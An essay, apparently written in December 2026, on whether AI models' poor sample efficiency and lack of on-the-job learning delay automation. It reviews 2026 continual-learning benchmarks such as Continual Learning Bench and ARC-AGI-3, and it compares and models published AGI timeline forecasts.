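Some algorithms save a larger share of the computation as training grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that saves a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000 at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most past gains to such algorithms. According to a comment on the forum post *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, the paper used specific algorithms to explain a 6,930-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier estimate put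 the total saving at 22,000-fold. That leaves a factor of about 3 for data and everything else. But the paper's figures stop in 2023, before most of the spending on expert material that Patel describes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also credited algorithms, writing in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote separately that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both statements suggest that extra computation was not the main cause of the growth. Kaplan's statement conflicts with Patel's view only if "algorithmic" excludes better data, and people often use the word more broadly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver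 of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer for that reason.

Greenblatt distinguishes pretraining data from expert-written material. He says pretraining data improved mainly because researchers learned how to select and filter web pages, which he counts as an algorithmic improvement. He thinks labs could have skipped the last two doublings of expert-written material with little loss, because better knowledge of which practice environments to build mattered more, and AI now does much of the building. He guesses that labs spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil is also a small share of the economy, at 1.5%, but the economy would stop without it.

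Greenblatt's proposed test would be more informative than spending figures. It would apply two sets of post-training methods to the same pretrained model, today's with very few experts and 2024's with very many. He expects today's methods to do quite well. If they did, Patel's picture of a model assembled from expert examples would look much less accurate.

Neither side of this argument has shown that models have become much more sample-efficient. The savings above are in compute efficiency, meaning that developers need less computation to reach a given ability. Suppose a lab has a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, and a better design reaches the same ability with 2 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. Training then takes 60% less computation but twice as much data.

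Even when training needs less computation and less data, the need for data usually falls more slowly. When model size and data are balanced, the best amount of data grows roughly with the square root of computation. Patel and Han's 15-fold saving in computation would therefore cut the number of tokens only about fourfold, while the gap is at least 50,000-fold.

### Is it the wrong target?

Nathan Lambert thinks the field should worry less about the gap. In a comment on Patel's essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared the preoccupation with sample efficiency and continual learning to the bad career strategy of working on weaknesses instead of using strengths. The human brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but he wrote that reproducing it might take $100 trillion of research, and that AI built on existing technology will be extremely transformative anyway.

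Patel accepts much of this, at least for common office tasks, where labs can afford very inefficient training. He replied to Lambert that the comparison with people still helps identify what researchers have to solve before AGI. He also wrote that if models can be this useful while learning so inefficiently, a system that learned as efficiently as a person and could also be copied, run faster and trained on far more data would be "far scarier and wilder".

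## 2026: Tests of whether agents improve with experience

The data gap concerns learning before release, so it doesn't show whether an agent gets better as it works. In 2026 several research groups built tests to find out. In the best-controlled tests, agents with fixed weights gain from experience, mainly by remembering facts and getting started sooner. But the tests are short, and few compare agents with people.

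### Why a high score doesn't show learning

An ordinary benchmark gives a model each question in a fresh session and averages the results. In a talk for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, compared this to watching a person do one task after another while pretending they forget each one before starting the next.

Letting a model keep its memory from question to question isn't enough to test whether it learns. Asawa's example is AIME, a mathematics competition in which doing the first problem hardly helps with the second. If a model's score stays flat over such a sequence, the model may be unable to learn, or there may have been nothing to learn. If the score rises, the later questions may have been easier. A high average may show only that the model was good to begin with.

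Asawa therefore sets three requirements for a test of learning. The tasks must share some hidden structure that the agent can discover. Earlier tasks must give the agent information that helps with later ones. The tasks must also leave room for improvement that a stronger model couldn't achieve just by knowing more at the start. Researchers run each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before every task, and take the difference between the two scores as the amount the system gained from experience.

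### Six kinds of work with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to fixing software bugs, querying a database, tracking radio signals, forecasting furniture sales, estimating patients' survival from medical studies, and playing poker. The sequences range from 12 sales forecasts to 120 poker hands.

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The researchers disguised the column names and made the data inconsistent, so that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. After question 20, the researchers change the database, so some of what the agent has learned is out of date.

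To compare fields with different scoring scales, they calculate a normalized gain:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

Suppose a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. Memory has added 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the gain is 25%. A system usually can't reach a gain of 100%. In the database task, for example, it would have to answer every question correctly without making any exploratory queries.

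The best average gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. Its scores in the six fields imply these gains:

| Field | Normalized gain |
|---|---|
| Forecasting sales | 71% |
| Querying a database | 25% |
| Tracking radio signals | 24% |
| Fixing software bugs | 23% |
| Estimating patients' survival | 7% |
| Playing poker | 3% |

Without sales forecasting, the average would be about 16%. In that task the agent receives only the past year's sales from one store, but an agent with memory can combine several years and stores. Much of the gain therefore comes from keeping data, which is long-term memory, rather than from learning to forecast better. Memory also helps in tracking radio signals, because the agent has to remember transmitters that have gone quiet. The gains in databases and bug fixing are closer to those of a new employee learning their way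 around.

The survival task is the only one of the six in which the agent gets no score between problems. It has to notice for itself that studies with different column names measure the same things. The small gain on this task fits Greenblatt's suspicion that models judge their own work less reliably than people do. But the gain was even smaller in poker, where the agent sees a result after every hand and plays against opponents with fixed, exploitable habits.

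### Full history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. Some kept the whole history in context, while others used notes, playbooks or search. By late November 2026, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, showed somewhat different gains for the same systems:

| System | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Average cost per run |
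|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Opus 4.7, full history | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 with a playbook | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 with a notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

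The results suggest that most of the memory systems in the paper were no better than keeping the full history in context. The paper goes further and concludes that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is true of the playbook, and of the notepad when Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 used it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with a notepad than with its full history. Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, matched plain context in the paper and is ahead of it on the leaderboard. In the database task, Claude Code gained 44%, compared with 25% for the same model with its full history. The sequences were also short enough to keep in full, whereas an employee's six months of conversation would not fit in any current context window.

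Agents often kept wrong early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Asawa suggested that an agent may find it harder to revise a belief after writing it in its notes. In the survival task, one agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups came from a different kind of study and gave all 28 the same estimate, although it had already seen evidence about them in earlier studies.

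Agents could also overreact to the latest result. One decided it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. It then decided this was too low, and its next forecast rose from 321 to 580. A person with both results would probably have chosen a forecast in between.

### Five levels without a reset

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is larger and closer to office work but lacks the comparison with a reset. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, drawn from 89 professional roles. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent works out which later fixes affect the team's chips, tests and adapts them, and then writes a notice for customers. The later levels draw on files and findings from the earlier ones.

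An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and any levels it doesn't reach count as failures. In the first trial, it gets one attempt per level. In the second, if it fails a level, it is told the broad type of problem and can revise its work once. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. It finished 23.3% of the tasks in the second trial. Across all 17 systems, feedback and a revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

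Some of that increase could come from luck or extra effort on the second attempt rather than from learning. The design also doesn't separate learning across levels from the ability the agent started with. An agent that learned nothing, but had an 86% chance of passing the first level and a 72% chance of passing each later one, would finish 23% of tasks and pass 50% of levels, close to Opus 5's 23.3% and 47.7%.

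Once Opus 5 reached a level, its chance of passing was 66% at level 2, 69% at level 3, 85% at level 4 and 70% at level 5. The rates don't rise steadily, but that doesn't rule out learning. The checklists get longer at higher levels, which probably makes them harder, while the tasks an agent is still working on are likely to be the ones that suit it, which would raise its pass rate.

The exam's developers say that resetting the agent's notes before each task would show how much it gains from earlier tasks. Their software can also start an agent at any level with the files it needs, so researchers could test learning between levels by comparing an agent that starts at level 4 with one that has worked its way up to that level.

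Grading adds some uncertainty. An AI grader checks each submission against an average of 27 requirements, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. In a sample, the grader agreed with people on 96.9% of requirements. If that rate holds throughout, the grader makes almost one mistake per level on average, and wrongly marking a single requirement as unmet fails the agent.

### Does one research project help with the next?

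The choice of tasks matters as much as the reset. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests for putting tasks in a row without analysing how the tasks relate. They built controlled sequences of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning to test whether agents remember useful experience and combine lessons from several tasks.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents get better at machine-learning research as they work through related problems. For each problem, an agent has 30 minutes to build a program that makes the best predictions it can from a dataset, such as traffic or electricity records. One copy of the agent keeps its session and files from one problem to the next, while another starts afresh each time.

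The researchers measure the final score and how quickly the agent finds good solutions. For speed, they take the best score reached so far at each moment and average it over the half hour. All scores run from 0 to 100. An agent that finds an 80-point solution after 3 minutes and never improves on it gets a speed score of 72. If it takes 15 minutes to find that solution, it gets 40.

| Agent | Final score without memory | Change in final score with memory | Change in speed measure with memory |
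|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |

Memory made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. Agents with memory led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, and by 1.2 points at the end. Nearly all the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from that solution being better. Once the researchers controlled for both, memory didn't help any of the agents improve on that first solution.

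In another experiment, each agent started afresh but received written lessons, either from earlier tasks in the same series or from an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of lesson changed the final score by about the same amount, so the specific content seems to have mattered little. Relevant lessons could even do harm, as when some very specific ones led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

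### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) provides the clearest comparison with people, though it tests learning within a single game. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scores each completed level by comparing the player's number of actions with a human baseline:

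level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The ratio is capped at 1.15. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The test therefore measures sample efficiency, with each action counted as a piece of experience and no limit or penalty on how long the AI thinks.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

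The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test if at least two of them finished it. The median also leaves out anyone who failed to complete the level, so Astra's lead in actions is only over the people who succeeded.

Astra's best score was 62.7% when the software carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to write. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compacted that reasoning when it grew too long. The weights were the same both times, so the notes must have left out something useful, even within one game. The gap may partly reflect how OpenAI designed Astra to work.

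Such settings had already caused a dispute over an earlier model. As The Decoder reported, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol with two additional settings could beat Opus 5 on the test. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as developers report them and their cost.

The foundation doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

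### How much of a job the tests cover

Most of these sequences are far shorter than a job. Qin and colleagues gave agents three to five tasks in a row, and Asawa and colleagues gave them between 12 and 120. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally helped agents, but the gains varied widely between models and fields. Xia and colleagues used a longer sequence of 934 questions, spread over simulated workdays.

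Agents may stop improving after the first few examples, even with more experience. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on household tasks in a simulator. Without practice, the agents completed 3% to 12% of the harder tasks. After practising on two simpler, related tasks, they completed 16% to 52%. A single practice task made a large difference, and more brought no consistent improvement. The agents choose from a list of actions, some of which don't work, so they may be learning mainly how the simulator behaves, which takes only a few examples.

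Nearly all the tests also keep the weights fixed, though Xia and colleagues update them. Asawa expects one or two more years of easy progress from better use of context and notes, but thinks lasting ability will require changing the weights. He would even train models from scratch to be good learners. His benchmark can't yet test that view, because nobody has entered a system that updates its weights.

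Comparisons with people are rare outside ARC-AGI-3. Snorkel AI is still measuring how well people do on some Continual Learning Bench tasks. Until it finishes, nobody can tell whether a 25% gain is poor or close to what a capable newcomer would achieve with the same feedback. There is also no standard test of learning one person's taste, the ability Patel missed most in his podcast tools. Asawa says that such learning is very hard to score automatically and that models are bad at simulating users.

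### Do newer models gain more from experience?

Within a single task, newer models do learn better. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 100% in eight months is the strongest evidence. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, points the same way over longer periods. It gives agents 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fits a curve to their average score:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

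Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the agent would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β sets the shape of the curve. For GPT-5.4, the estimated S_max is 52% and t_mid is 1.2 hours. For GPT-5.5, they are 60% and 0.9 hours. The curves imply that GPT-5.4 rose from about 25% after one hour to 39% after twelve, and GPT-5.5 from 31% to 48%, so the newer model scored higher after one hour and improved more from there. But the curves don't separate what an agent gains by learning from what it gains by using the extra hours to work harder.

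Across tasks, however, memory helped weaker models more in Qin and colleagues' experiment. Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Opus 5, and GPT-5.4 gained more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suggest that stronger models have less room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation if scores near 100 are possible, because Opus 5 gained nothing despite being 20 points short of the maximum, while Sonnet gained about a quarter of the 30 points available to it. But noise in the data may make the last 20 points unattainable. The researchers also ran most comparisons only once, so a one-point difference means little.

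Continual Learning Bench gives similar results. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, though the margins of error overlap, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. In late November, the leaderboard still had no models released after April 2026. Epoch AI has more relevant data from EBR-Bench, its card-game test, in which an agent plays eight practice games before two that count. But since September, it has analysed its learning experiments on that test internally instead of publishing them as charts.

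Newer models perform better at the start of each new task, but the comparisons published so far don't show that they gain more from earlier tasks. None of those comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the models whose learning within a session has improved most.

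## December 2026: How many years the gap adds to forecasts

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their forecast dates much earlier, though they didn't conclude that anyone had solved learning on the job. Published tests don't yet show that newer models gain more from experience. How many years the gap adds depends on whether AI must learn as people do before it can take over most office work, how long a fix would take, and how quickly companies would adopt it.

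### The forecasts side by side

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI that at least equals the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the current forecast of the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo. The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

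| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is forecast | When | How much rests on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025, since revised | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 50% by 2032 | Nearly all |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents a company would hire in place of an intern | About 2035 | Part, alongside intelligence, images and sound, and computer use |
| Bouchard | Late 2025 | AGI | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 | Most, especially sample efficiency and generalisation |
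| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | All |
| Patel | December 2025, since revised | AGI | 2035 to 2045 | Most |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI as good as a video editor with six months on the job | 2027 to early 2029, at about even odds | Little, since he thinks long contexts may be enough |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026, revised | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Almost none directly |
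| Patel | November 2026, revised | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Little directly |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | He mainly doubts a sudden acceleration in AI progress |

These forecasts describe different events, so averaging their dates would be meaningless. A company might use Karpathy's digital intern years before AI could outperform every expert. The November forecasters also assume that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers and then find any missing learning methods itself.

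In June 2025, Patel forecast that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes in 2028 and learn the wider job that includes such a task in 2032. This suggests that the gap added roughly four years to his forecast.

### What the forecasters revised

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates three times this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

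In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) set out a simple way to estimate that date. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making engineers 2 times as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of 20. The wait is then:

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

This gives a date in spring 2028. The formula has no term for memory, practice or sample efficiency, so those weaknesses affect the answer only if they have already reduced the speed-up that engineers report. The group's full model is more complicated, but it still treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland moved his own forecast later partly because data might be harder to improve than this implies.

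In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues named this estimate as the biggest single reason for their change. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of AI having such a large effect by November.

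Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano and Lifland's group both assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would make their dates wrong for reasons unrelated to learning.

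Patel has changed his forecast date more than his view of what holds models back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeats that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

### Did labs release continual learning in 2026?

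In December 2025, Patel predicted that labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would count as real progress. With less than four weeks of the year left, no leading lab appears to have released a product under that name. The closest things are the notes that ChatGPT and Codex keep and Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer. The prediction looks wrong about the name, but there was some progress, since ChatGPT's memory improved.

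No public product bears out Sholto Douglas's bolder prediction, reported by Transformer, of a satisfying solution in 2026, though labs may have unreleased results.

Patel's 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast had already forecast, for the end of 2027, a system that learns from each week's work. If his 5 to 10 further years start from a release in 2027 instead of 2026, they end between 2032 and 2037. But labs have a strong incentive to be faster. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users, and that serving them currently does almost nothing to improve the model.

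### Practice that only the world can provide

Even a lab with excellent researchers might have nothing for its models to practise on. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI can't become good at most work without doing that work in the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at tests without getting much better at jobs.

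Reed argues that better sample efficiency can't make up for missing records, because a model that learns a thousand times as much from each record is no better off if no record of the task exists. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or raising money for a company, but it has very few step-by-step records of people doing either. He compares learning from this advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself.

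Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap either. An AI can't easily tell whether it is improving at something it doesn't yet understand. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can record customers' reactions to a new product before a company offers it to them.

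A model that learned on the job could collect this experience for itself. Reed answers that researchers would still need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero learned both chess and Go with the same method, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Human learning evolved among hunters, and it also works for string theory. A lab could develop a method on some digital tasks, try it on very different ones and on a few real jobs, and keep whatever worked.

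The human example supports Forethought better than AlphaZero does. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of games to learn each new one, so it shows that a method can carry over, but not that sample efficiency will. Still, labs can test methods on real work with willing customers, so Reed probably overstates how isolated their researchers would be. Forethought also concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, which is the starting point of the November forecasts.

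### Collecting a record of every job

The AI researcher Will DePue is much more optimistic about current methods. In *A Stargate for Data*, he argues that pretraining and reinforcement learning are already good enough for most knowledge work, and that what they lack is data about the work. He therefore expects the economy to automate only as fast as labs can collect records of its software, procedures and unusual cases. He estimates that spending on such data is about $7 billion a year and expects it to exceed $100 billion by 2030.

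DePue thinks the final pieces of data will be the most valuable. A dataset that improves a system by 1% may be worth little at first, but a great deal if it takes the system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. That makes it worthwhile to collect data even on rare cases, but it also means many small gaps can keep a person in the job.

Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation could produce more than 300 years of recorded experience in just four months by recording their screens and surroundings. For a role that only one person holds, the AI would have to shadow that person, which would take longer. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the research breakthroughs it expects. But that guess depends on the AI learning at least as efficiently as a person. With current methods, 300 years of experience might be far too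 little.

Companies may also refuse to share what they know. A reader of DePue's essay argued that firms with valuable private knowledge would be foolish to let a lab keep it, and proposed a model that learns inside the customer's own systems and passes nothing back. This would remove much of the need for a central collection, but someone would first have to solve learning on the job. Forethought suggests that a lab could instead train a model on one company's data for that company alone, though it would learn more slowly than a model trained on many firms' data.

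### Slow learning would remain

Yarrow Bouchard argues that continual learning wouldn't be enough, because a model could update itself after every correction and still be useless if it needed thousands of corrections to learn anything. As an example, Bouchard says AlphaStar played StarCraft for 60,000 years and a professional for at most 23, a ratio of more than 2,500. AlphaStar's published training speeds imply 13,000 years, which lowers the ratio to about 570, but that is still far too much practice for a job whose rules change every quarter.

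The objection is strong against ordinary training of the weights but weaker against in-context learning. It would lose most of its force if self-distillation worked over months of small lessons.

Bouchard also doubts that scaling can make up for inefficiency, citing Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the growth in reinforcement learning so far would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That seriously limits one method, but extra computation doesn't seem to have been the main source of recent progress.

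Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, which is hard to justify even if these objections are right. A bell-curve forecast centred on 2045 would need a standard deviation of less than four years to leave so small a chance before 2033. Bouchard names no central date and thinks AGI could be 30 or 120 years away, but greater uncertainty about how long the research will take makes it harder to rule out the next six years so firmly.

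### AGI that learns deep skills slowly

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks AGI could arrive without a breakthrough in continual learning, though such an AGI would learn deep skills more slowly than a person does. He argues that in-context learning lets a model adapt to a situation but could never make it as good at chess as the best players. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does teach deep skills, but developers choose the tasks by hand. He expects early continual learning products to help models adapt to situations rather than learn deep skills, so they would be valuable but wouldn't bring AGI much closer.

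In Nesov's alternative, models create the RLVR tasks that train their successors. He estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs about $12 billion a year, so three months costs $3 billion, which buys 300 trillion tokens at $10 per million. That is enough for almost a billion tasks if a model makes 16 attempts at each one and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. A system trained this way would learn a new deep skill in a later round of training rather than on the job.

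Nesov's arithmetic shows that a lab could afford the attempts, but the lab would also need to score them. A model can probably write millions of programming tasks with reliable tests. For the reasons Reed gives, it would have more trouble writing tasks that teach it what a nervous board wants from a finance report. If Nesov is right, poor learning on the job might not delay AGI much, but it would make AGI less useful to each company that used it.

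### What the proofs of 2026 change

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so Claude could try shorter versions and discard any that failed.

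A year earlier, Bouchard wrote that language models had not produced a single correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. That is no longer true, and it changed without anyone solving continual learning. The proof makes it much harder to argue that AI must learn as people do before it can do original intellectual work.

It is weaker evidence about office work, which rarely has a checker like Lean. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. Similarly, Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted,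 but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

The proofs are therefore good evidence for early automation of mathematics and much of programming. They would also be a reason to expect earlier automation in other fields if research on learning turned out to be similar to mathematics and programming. Part of that research is checkable, because a lab can count how many examples a new method needs to reach a given score, but the lab still needs a manager to judge whether the method learns a manager's taste.

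### A worked forecast

The following numbers are illustrative. Let p be the chance that broad automation needs a new way to learn on the job, F the number of years it takes to find one, and R the number of years companies then need to put AI to work. The average wait is:

T = pF + R

If p is 60%, F is 6 and R is 3, the wait is 0.6 × 6 + 3 = 6.6 years, which ends in mid-2033. The learning gap accounts for 3.6 of those years. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at these values.

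| Input | Low value | High value | Wait at low value | Wait at high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fix is needed (p) | 20% | 100% | 4.2 years | 9.0 years | 4.8 years |
| Time to find a fix (F) | 1 year | 19 years | 3.6 years | 14.4 years | 10.8 years |
| Rollout (R) | 1 year | 8 years | 4.6 years | 11.6 years | 7.0 years |

The low value for F is close to Amodei's hope of a fix within a year or two, and the high value is the upper end of Sutskever's range. The low value for R is Forethought's guess for competitive industries. The time to find a fix changes the result most because forecasters disagree about it so much. But an extra year of rollout adds a full year to the wait, while an extra year of research adds 0.6 years.

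The chance that a fix is needed (p) matters a lot only if the fix is slow. Raising p from 20% to 100% adds less than a year to the forecast if the fix takes one year (F = 1), but about 15 years if it takes 19. Patel and Amodei disagreed about both inputs in 2025. Patel in effect set p close to 100%, while Amodei's p was much lower and his F was short.

The average also combines two very different outcomes. With the original numbers, there is a 40% chance that the wait is 3 years, ending in late 2029, and a 60% chance that it is 9 years, ending in late 2035. A forecaster who reports the median date would say 2035. A fairly small change of mind about whether learning is necessary, such as lowering p from 60% to 40%, would move that forecast six years earlier, to 2029.

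This formula probably overstates the delay from the gap, because AI has other weaknesses that developers have to fix anyway, as Greenblatt stressed in his reply to Patel. Suppose fixing those takes 3 years and researchers work on everything at once. The gap then adds 0.6 × (6 − 3) = 1.8 years instead of 3.6, and a gap that took only 2 years to fix would add nothing. Rollout could also take less time, since companies would have less to reorganise around a model that learned how they work. If that cut rollout from 3 years to 1, it would offset 2 of the years spent waiting for the fix.
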